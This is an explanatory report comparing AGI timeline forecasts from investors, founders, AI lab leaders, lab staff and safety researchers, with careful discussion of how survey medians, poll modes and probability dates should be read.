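# Who Expects AGI by 2030: Timeline Estimates of Investors, Technologists and AI Safety Researchers

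## What it means to expect AGI by 2030

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of work. People who follow the field closely disagree widely about when it will arrive. The top answer in an anonymous November 2025 poll of start-up founders and investors was 2030 (Heath, *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, 2025). In February 2026 the median answer in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 2033 ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). In spring 2026 a panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

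These numbers are not directly comparable. The founders' and investors' 2030 is the most popular answer in a poll, which may not be near the middle of the answers. The safety leaders' 2033 is the midpoint of 59 people's estimates. The experts' 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel did not consider certain.

### What would have to arrive

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from programs that do only one thing well. A chess engine beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, while an AGI could draft a contract, fix software and plan an experiment, much as an able employee might. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts" and discusses eight of them, including doing most economically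 valuable work at human level and changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) says there is no generally accepted test either. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it.

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, the date people use it widely, and the date it measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. The gaps between these dates can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector, though software spreads faster than electric motors did.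 A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. Most AGI forecasts are about when the system first exists.

### Who gives the dates

Six groups matter most. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies. Founders start and run such companies, and many build products on AI models that other firms have trained. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, and their leaders and staff see new systems before the public does. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that they have a better view of the technology but also an interest in sounding optimistic when they raise funds.

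Safety researchers work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI by doing research, working on policy or running organisations. A person who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to choose this career, so the group probably leans towards early dates. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises when people join a group partly because of the belief that a survey measures. It can also affect surveys of founders, investors and lab staff.

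Published AI researchers are a much wider group, covering anyone who has written papers for the main AI conferences and journals, in any specialty. Many of them do not work on AGI, which weakens the selection effect. But forecasting is a different skill from research, as 80,000 Hours argues, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have no special insight into where the whole field is going. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes superforecasters as the people with the best track record at predicting geopolitical events. They may know little about AI, however, and a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

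The groups overlap. Eli Lifland, a leader of the superforecasting team Samotsvety, also worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Some surveys mix groups on purpose. The expert panel behind the 2050 figure had 339 members from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first results.

### A forecast as a spread of years

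A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is rarely a single year. A careful forecaster spreads probability over future years, perhaps giving a little to 2028 and a little more to 2029, and leaves some for the possibility that AGI never arrives. Adding up the probabilities through a given year gives the chance that AGI will exist by the end of that year. The forecaster's 25% date is the year in which this total reaches 25%, and the 50% date is the year in which it reaches 50%, when AGI is as likely as not to exist.

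The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its expert panel for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, counting it as having arrived if most of the panel agreed that it had. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked for dates on the assumption that AGI does arrive before 2100, which makes the answers easy to misread. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the middle half of the probability covers 26 years.

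These percentages assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by each year is lower. Multiplying them by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, reading "median 2050" as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 puts the experts' forecast several years too early.

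Giving a 25% date as well as a 50% date shows how likely forecasters think an earlier arrival is. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median 25% date was about 2032 and the median 50% date was 2047, according to 80,000 Hours. For the safety leaders of February 2026, the corresponding dates were 2030 and 2033. The comparison is loose because the two surveys defined AGI differently and took place more than two years apart, but the groups' 50% dates are fourteen years apart and their 25% dates only about two. The typical published researcher doubted that AGI would come soon but did not rule it out.

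### Counting people and averaging probabilities

Expecting AGI by 2030 means giving it at least a 50% chance of existing by the end of that year, or equivalently, having a 50% date of 2030 or earlier. Someone who puts the chance at 40% does not expect AGI by 2030 in this sense, though they would not be very surprised if it arrived by then.

Surveys can therefore report two quite different percentages for the same year: the share of people who expect AGI by then, and the average probability they give it. If ten people each put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40%, their average is 40%, but the share who expect it is zero. If four people instead say 85% and six say 10%, the average and the share are both 40%, but the average doesn't show how divided the group is. The share can also change a lot when people revise their estimates slightly. If the ten people who said 40% all moved to 50%, the share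 who expect AGI by 2030 would rise from zero to 100%.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports both kinds of number. Only 22% of respondents (13 of 59) expect AGI by 2030, in the sense of giving it at least an even chance by then. The 48 who also answered an optional question about their 25% date gave a median of 2030, so the typical one sees about a one in four chance of AGI by that year. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. They would be far apart for 2035, because 73% of respondents give AGI at least an even chance by then.

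The share of experts who expect an event can still be evidence of how likely it is. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say will not. The experts' disagreement would not be a good reason to board it. The example supports caution, but the chance of an explosion is not necessarily 30%, because it depends on how confident each expert is and how much each should be trusted.

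### Why surveys report medians

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is their sum divided by the number of answers, and one very late date can distort it. If five people give 50% dates of 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2120, the median is 2033 and the mean is roughly 2050, later than four of the five answers. If the last person says "never" instead of 2120, the mean is undefined, while the median is still 2033. This matters a good deal for surveys of published AI researchers, because some expect AGI within a few years and others in hundreds of years.

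Outliers distort the mean of probabilities less, because probabilities have fixed limits, but they still distort it. The safety leaders also estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25%, but nine people who answered 70% or above pulled the mean up to 34%. The same people's mean and median years for a 50% chance of AGI were only a year apart, 2034 and 2033, because nobody gave a year later than 2045.

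The top answer in a poll is a different measure. Suppose 100 people each name one year. Twenty-five choose 2030, 15 choose an earlier year, and the other 60 are spread over the two decades after 2030, with no more than five on any one year. The top answer is 2030, although most of the group thinks AGI will come later. The founders and investors in the November 2025 poll also named one year each and gave no probabilities, and the published result doesn't give enough information to work out how many of them expected AGI by 2030.

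People often confuse one person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. A person's 50% date is the median of that person's own probability distribution, and a survey then takes the median of many people's 50% dates. The safety leaders' 2033 is thus a median of medians. Half of their 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which shows only that the respondents' midpoints lie close together, not that each respondent was confident. In the comments under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader compared this range with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Kokotajlo's 10% date was 2027 and his 90% date 2195. Another commenter replied that Kokotajlo's range reflects one person's uncertainty, while the survey's range reflects how much people's midpoints differ.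 Fifty-nine people could all have a 50% date of 2033 and each be as unsure as Kokotajlo.

### What depends on the date

Investors have the most direct interest in when AGI arrives. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its backers' money, so AGI in 2033 falls within the life of a fund raised in 2026 and AGI in 2050 falls outside it. Data centres and chip factories also have to earn back their cost within a limited number of years. Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that a venture capitalist and a government official could accept the same forecast and act differently, because they weigh the gains from innovation against the risks to security in different ways.

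Safety leaders who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less on it. The survey does not show why. Short timelines may make people worry about misalignment, or the same view of the technology may produce both. Shorter timelines also went with higher estimates of existential risk, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

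Laws take years to write and bring into force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), almost all of the 350 foreign policy specialists agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s, even a yearly official assessment will come too slowly to guide decisions. They want governments to prepare for early AGI as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely, without waiting for agreement on the odds. For that purpose, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving can be more useful than the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

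*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 panel in New York that showed how little agreement there is on what counts as AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a founder of the brain-implant companies Neuralink and Science Corporation, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak also said that today's models already count as AGI. If he is right, it is too late to put laws in place before AGI arrives.

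## Investors and start-up founders: AGI is here or close

Some venture capitalists have also argued in print that AGI has already arrived, as Hodak believes. The fullest of these arguments is *2026: This is AGI*, an essay that the Silicon Valley venture firm Sequoia Capital published in January 2026. Others expect AGI in a year or so. There is much less evidence about what investors as a group believe, and most of it comes from one question in a conference poll.

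### AGI as "the ability to figure things out"

Sequoia's partners once asked some leading researchers how they defined AGI. The researchers replied that they each had their own definition, but would know it when they saw it. Sequoia defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The firm calls this a functional definition and says that investors have no "moral authority" to propose a technical one. It reasons that someone with a job to get done cares much more about whether the AI can do it than about how. Sequoia accepts that such a loose definition will not settle any philosophical debates.

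The essay breaks the ability into three parts, which a capable person also has: knowledge, reasoning and iteration. A model acquires knowledge in pre-training, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. Its reasoning improves when it spends more computing power working through a problem before it answers. Iteration means trying something, detecting that it failed and trying something else. It comes from long-running agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal without being told each one. Sequoia dates the three parts to ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and Claude Code and other coding agents around the start of 2026. Only iteration was new when Sequoia wrote, so the claim that AGI had just arrived depends on it.

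Sequoia illustrates the idea with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The person must be technical enough to earn engineers' respect and enjoy being on Twitter. The search takes 31 minutes and starts with job titles on LinkedIn, which turn up hundreds of profiles but do not show who is good at the work. The agent then looks at conference talks on YouTube, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. About a dozen of them have a real following on Twitter. The agent narrows these to three who have been posting less in the past three months, which can be a sign of losing interest in a job. One has just moved to a new role, and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works for a firm that recently laid off marketing staff, and the agent drafts her an email.

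The story makes the definition clear, but it is weak evidence that agents can do this reliably. Sequoia does not name the founder or the agent, and the story ends before the candidate replies. She might have posted less because she was on holiday. Sequoia admits that agents still make things up, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. It calls these failures "increasingly fixable" but gives no figure for how often they happen.

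The essay's forecast is more cautious than its title. Sequoia estimates that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes. It cites a finding by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, that this length doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, half an hour becomes a full working day after four doublings, or 28 months, which leads to 2028. Sequoia extrapolates to a year of an expert's work in 2034 and a century of it in 2037. Someone who reserved the term AGI for a system that could do a year's work unaided could therefore accept Sequoia's account of the technology and still date AGI to 2034, a year later than the safety leaders' median.

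That extrapolation already looks slow. It starts at 30 minutes in January 2026 and doubles every seven months, so it would not reach three hours until the middle of 2027. But in May 2026 METR measured a task length of 3 hours 6 minutes, at an 80% success rate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"; Lee, 2026). The comparison is rough because Sequoia does not say what success rate it counts as reliable.

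Foundation Capital, another venture firm, dates AGI even earlier. *Narrative power in the AI era*, an essay the firm published by an author who has worked in AI since 2006, says "We blew past AGI". It defines AGI as matching or exceeding human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks and says AI reached that level by the middle of 2025, before the coding agents that Sequoia considers essential. As evidence, it lists tests on which leading systems had reached the human score, such as image classification, reading comprehension and competition mathematics. The two firms agree that AGI is here, but for different reasons, so a reader who doubts that test scores measure ability at work could reject Foundation Capital's argument and still accept Sequoia's.

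Some founders agree with them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the model developer Cohere, said in June 2026 that AGI has probably been reached, because today's AI can "basically exceed human capabilities" on any problem. Newcomer's *CVAI London* (2026), a conference report from a start-up and venture capital newsletter, also quotes him as saying that, apart from coding, AI has left almost everything inside large companies "essentially untouched". Both statements can be true if Gomez counts AGI as reached when the first capable system exists, rather than when it is widely used.

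### "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich, the founder of the venture firm Air Street Capital, publishes an annual survey of AI called the State of AI Report. Each edition ends with predictions for the following year, which he grades in the next edition. The edition published on 8 October 2026 has nine, listed in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight each describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who pays when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase.

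The prediction includes no definition of AGI and does not specify who will decide whether it came true. Lee found only one reason given for it, that AI is progressing very fast. In *State of AI Report 2026*, an essay introducing the new edition, Benaich (2026) discusses three of the nine predictions, but not the one about AGI. The essay does give plenty of evidence of fast progress. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led 26% of the company's model research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But Benaich also calls the abilities of the best models "spiky" and says that no one has yet shown AI improving itself over a long period without human help.

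Lee assessed how easily someone with only public information could judge each of the nine predictions a year later. He rated four easy, two middling and two hard, and said the one about AGI could not be graded at all. He also defended it, arguing that leaving the term undefined may be more honest because the choice of definition largely decides the answer, with AGI far off under a strict definition and already here under a loose one. He added that the prediction may be closer to a proclamation for the report's tenth year than to a measurement.

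The defence explains why Benaich might avoid a definition, but without one the forecast has almost no content. AGI had already existed for nine months by Sequoia's definition when Benaich predicted it, and under a strict enough definition the prediction could fail even if AI progressed as fast in 2027 as he expects. Two of his other predictions give a better idea of what he has in mind. In one, an agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of working for customers, without an upgrade to the model. In the other, a team of AI agents sets its own agenda and beats human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Lee rates both hard to judge, because companies measure failure in different ways and there is no agreed standard for beating human researchers. But they describe abilities, learning on the job and doing original research, that a sceptic might want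 to see before using the word AGI.

Benaich grades his ordinary predictions strictly. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counts two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. He predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising by agents would reach $5 billion. People started shopping through agents, but neither figure was established, so he recorded a miss. He gave himself partial credit for his prediction that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, because several groups reported discoveries but experts did not broadly agree that they were significant. He counted a Chinese model's first place on a major leaderboard as a hit, but notes that it led on one kind of task, not overall.

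Since 2018 the report has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, or 48%. Two hits out of ten is the lowest share for any year, followed by three out of eight for the predictions made in 2018. Most of the earlier predictions were about much smaller events than AGI, such as a takeover failing or a start-up going public, so the 48% is not a good estimate of the chance of AGI in 2027. The closest precedent is probably a 2023 prediction, which Benaich graded a miss, that self-improving agents would far outperform the best existing systems in a complex setting, such as a big-budget video game or scientific work.

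The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes the predictions as "written to be graded", which is true of the other eight.

### One poll, one question

The hosts of the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco, including Newcomer, ran the November 2025 poll of founders and investors before the event and announced the results on stage. Heath (2025) says in *What insiders really think about the AI race*, the original newsletter version of his report, that more than 300 attendees took part. Founders of AI companies were the largest group, followed by investors, others in the industry such as engineers and product managers, and then journalists.

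The organisers asked in what year an independent committee of experts, set up under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, would declare that AGI had arrived, rather than when it would actually arrive. The distinction matters commercially because, as Foundation Capital explains, OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on the declaration of AGI. This turned a vague term into a contractual problem. At the time of the poll, neither company had said who would sit on the committee or how it would decide.

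An answer of 2030 could therefore reflect several different beliefs. A founder who agreed with Foundation Capital that AGI already existed might still have expected five years of argument before a committee said so. An investor who expected AGI in 2035 might have thought the committee would set a low bar. Official recognition usually comes after the event, so the answers are probably somewhat later than the dates these people would give for AGI itself, but the poll cannot show by how much. Heath warns that the complexity of the agreement may have affected the result, but he still reads 2030 as a sign that the group lacked faith in big near-term improvements. The same answer might have seemed bold at, say, a general conference of economists.

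The organisers also published only the top answer to the AGI question, whereas they reported medians for two others, on OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's market value. The AGI figure is therefore less informative than the financial ones.

The result also doesn't separate investors from founders. The number of investors who answered is not public, and their typical answer could be well before or after 2030 without changing the poll's top answer. The sample is probably skewed too, since everyone who answered had signed up for an AI conference. The poll is now more than a year old, so it predates Sequoia's essay and all the progress of 2026. Renbarger (2026), in *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*, announced another San Francisco summit for 12 November 2026, but no newer AGI date from its audience seems to be public. There is good evidence that some prominent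 venture capitalists think AGI is here or will be by 2027, but very little evidence about what the typical venture capitalist expects, so the common claim that the profession expects AGI by 2030 is poorly supported.

### Investors who doubt it, or have stopped asking

Many people at the 2025 summit did not seem interested in when AGI would arrive. AGI was a major theme at the first Cerebral Valley conference, in 2023, where one founder said on stage that "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI released GPT-10. Newcomer's *Hello, From Cerebral Valley*, published just before that event, asked readers when AGI would come into being. Two and a half years later, Heath wrote that no one cared about AGI any more. Speakers wanted to talk about winning customers and building products people would pay for. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) also reported in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble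 Fears* that AGI was fading from the conversation, and that much work remained to make agents reliable enough for important business tasks.

Sequoia's essay, published two months later, fits this mood better than its title suggests. After declaring that AGI is here, Sequoia closes by asking founders which kinds of work they can now sell and how they should price it. Sequoia calls today's agents AGI mainly to urge founders to build more ambitious companies.

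Other investors and founders doubt the consequences that people usually associate with AGI. R. Martin Chavez, vice chairman of the investment firm Sixth Street, told the London summit in June 2026 that he does not expect AI to replace office workers on a large scale. He says that Goldman Sachs, where he used to be chief information officer, employs far more people after 15 years of automation than before, though they do completely different things. Winston Weinberg, the founder of the legal AI company Harvey, also did not expect AI to replace most white-collar work in the next few years, according to Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*. Sequoia Capital uses Harvey as an example of AGI, arguing that its agents do the work of a junior lawyer. Weinberg and Sequoia may agree about what the product can do, but they differ on how large its consequences will be.

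Tangermann's *What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing* reported in autumn 2025 that many technical insiders also privately thought AI was overhyped. This is an impression drawn from conversations, not a count, and someone can think AI is oversold today and still expect AGI by 2030.

### Do their investments colour their dates?

The obvious objection to investors' forecasts is that investors own shares in the companies that would benefit. Renbarger and colleagues wrote that the venture capitalists on stage in 2025 were "of course talking their book", meaning they were promoting their own investments. The setting encouraged this, since the venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Index Ventures sponsored the summit, and a start-up used its time on stage to announce a $100 million funding round the two firms had led.

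Sequoia's essay is open to the same objection. It says readers can already "hire" four families of AI models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. Newcomer reported that by June 2026 Sequoia had backed OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Sequoia had also invested in Harvey and the medical company OpenEvidence, two of the specialist businesses that the essay presents as examples of AGI at work. The essay does not say which of its examples Sequoia has a stake in. Benaich is more open, and names several of his holdings where he discusses their work.

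It is less clear whether these interests favour earlier or later dates. An investor gains if customers believe that AI is useful today and if other investors believe that the largest gains are still to come. Foundation Capital describes a loop in which a bigger story attracts more money, the money buys computing power and talent, and the resulting progress makes the story more believable. It argues that "superintelligence" is a better story than AGI because it has no defined endpoint and can justify investment indefinitely. If so, investors profit most by saying that AGI has arrived and something greater is coming, which is roughly what Foundation Capital says. But investors' beliefs may also explain their holdings, since people who expect AI to be transformative are more likely to invest in it.

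A fund can bet heavily on AGI by 2030 while believing that it probably won't happen. Investors can point out that, unlike commentators, they lose money if they are wrong, and their bets are some evidence of what they believe. Backers put $650 million into Recursive, a start-up that is trying to build AI that improves itself, and they would hardly have done so if they thought the goal was impossible. But an investment is much less informative than a date by which the investor gives AGI a 50% chance. Suppose a stake has a 15% chance of returning ten times its cost and will otherwise be worthless. On average it returns one and a half times its cost, so it is worth buying even though the buyer will probably lose everything. Elad Gil, a prominent solo investor, used similar logic at the 2025 summit when he said that anyone who thinks the leading AI companies could still grow five- or tenfold should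 perhaps keep investing in them.

Investors can also buy shares that they think are overpriced. In an anonymous survey of 57 people at the London summit, 56% said that AI was in a bubble, though nearly all of them thought it would not burst in 2026. Asked which private company they would most like to own at its current valuation, 54% named Anthropic.

If financial interest inflates investors' public forecasts, their anonymous forecasts should be more cautious. The 2025 poll offers a small test. Renbarger and colleagues noticed that the anonymous answers were more restrained than the talk on stage, and gave OpenAI's revenue as an example. The company expected to end 2025 with revenue of about $20 billion a year, and the median respondent predicted $30 billion for the end of 2026. The more restrained anonymous answers are consistent with inflated public forecasts, although only a few of the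 people in the room spoke on stage.

The cautious private answer turned out to be too low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion by late summer 2026, according to Benaich, and the median guess would be right only if OpenAI accounted for less than a third of that. The enthusiasts on stage may have been promoting their own investments, but they were closer to the truth on this question. Todd similarly found that the leaders of AI companies, who have larger financial stakes than most investors, were only a little too optimistic over 18 months. Events they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. He did not assess venture capitalists' forecasts, and delays could be much longer for forecasts about 2030.

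## Leaders and staff of AI companies: around 2030 or sooner

The leaders of the top AI companies give dates between 2026 and about 2030, and OpenAI's president believes AGI is already here. But they are predicting different things, and some changed their dates or wording during 2026. There is much less evidence about what their employees expect. The best evidence is an interview study and a public statement, both about when AI will be able to do AI research, which may not happen at the same time as AGI.

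### What each leader has predicted

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In June 2026 he expected it around 2030, give or take a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026). In October he said he was "updating nearer and nearer" and told the Wall Street Journal to expect AGI in two to three years, between October 2028 and October 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

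The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) followed Hassabis's revisions through the year in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, or mid-2029 to mid-2031. His October forecast of two to three years moved the early end of that range about eight months earlier and the late end about 20 months earlier. Kanchwala found that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, so the exact trend is uncertain.

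澎湃新闻 links the latest revision partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier DeepMind system, on the hardest problems in predicting how molecules bind to proteins. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about AGI because a specialised system can improve greatly without becoming more general.

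Hassabis has also proposed a test of AGI in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Hardly any human physicist could do that, so a system might do most people's jobs well and still fail. If his forecast of two to three years refers to passing this test, it is bolder than some forecasts with earlier dates.

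Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. At Davos in January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. The forecast is nearly two years old, and the period it points to, January 2027 to January 2028, has not yet begun.

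Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). More recently he has talked about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. The term has no agreed threshold, and Altman uses it loosely. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). In July 2026 he said that the singularity had more or less arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has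 arrived*, 2026). But in a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026), which conflicts with his July remark if both are taken literally.

Altman also said in the December interview that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. In his earlier essay, he expected systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026 and thought robots that can do real-world tasks might follow in 2027, but neither would amount to AGI. Of all these statements, only the 2025 forecast gives a date for AI that surpasses people at everything.

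Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the boldest claim when he told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI officially defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes alongside his claim. Brockman's own description was vaguer. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

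OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court. These tasks are useful, but they fall well short of showing that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fried notes that it was still unclear how well Astra would do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

The leaders' dates are close together, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the dates don't seem to depend mainly on how each leader defines AGI. Musk's "smarter than any human" sounds harder to achieve than Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all tasks", yet his dates are no later. The leaders also gave no probabilities, so readers have to guess how confident they are. The middle of Hassabis's latest range is spring 2029 and the middle of Amodei's is summer 2027. If those are their 50% dates, both expect AGI by 2030.

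### OpenAI's target for 2028

OpenAI also said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim about the intern at the company's developer conference. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME magazine cover story about OpenAI, says the company's automated research system can do a week of a junior AI researcher's work.

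A target is different from a prediction, because a company that wants its staff to hurry may choose a date that it has only a 30% chance of meeting. It can also improve its chances by giving the project more people and computing power. OpenAI will probably also decide for itself whether it has succeeded. The target does show that the company thinks March 2028 is possible, and the later goal is more believable because OpenAI met the earlier one. But the step from intern to researcher is large, because an intern usually works on problems that someone else has chosen.

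An automated AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI either. It might be excellent at writing code and running experiments but poor at teaching children or negotiating a contract. AGI could follow quickly if the automated researcher led to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster each time. Otherwise, OpenAI could meet its target in 2028 and still be many years from AGI.

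### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about this possibility with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviews were about AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which is a much lower bar than AGI.

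Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen gave the most common reason, that it would make every other risk from AI worse. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. These answers don't necessarily mean that the researchers expected automation soon, because someone may call a distant risk urgent if preparing for it takes a long time.

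Seventeen participants expected roughly the same sequence. AI would first speed up researchers' work, especially coding, then take over parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research projects by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how long it would take.

The study gives no median date. The closest it comes is a lab researcher's remark about METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the trend is real, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar", and reaching 40-hour tasks might take "another five doublings". At one doubling every seven months, that would take just under three years, until the summer of 2028, a few months after OpenAI's target. Progress since the remark has probably been faster, as the comparison with Sequoia's extrapolation suggests.

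Most of the researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts often cannot recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

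Not everyone fitted the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A researcher at a frontier lab thought AI research might be automated and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, although the team also sought out critics. One author devised the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories. The difference between seven lab researchers and nine academics is therefore only suggestive. The interviews also took place before any of the progress made in 2026.

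### A statement by 1,171 employees

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

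Some signatories went further in their comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that can beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after he had spent three years evaluating what AI can do.

But signing the statement does not show that an employee expects automated AI research soon. The statement describes what the companies believe, so an employee who doubts that automation is close could still accept it as accurate. It also gives no date or probability for "could be close". And the request makes sense even if early automation is unlikely, because international agreements take years to negotiate. Someone who saw a 15% chance of automated AI research by 2030 might sign as a precaution. Laura Weidinger, a researcher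 at Google, began her comment with the condition "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

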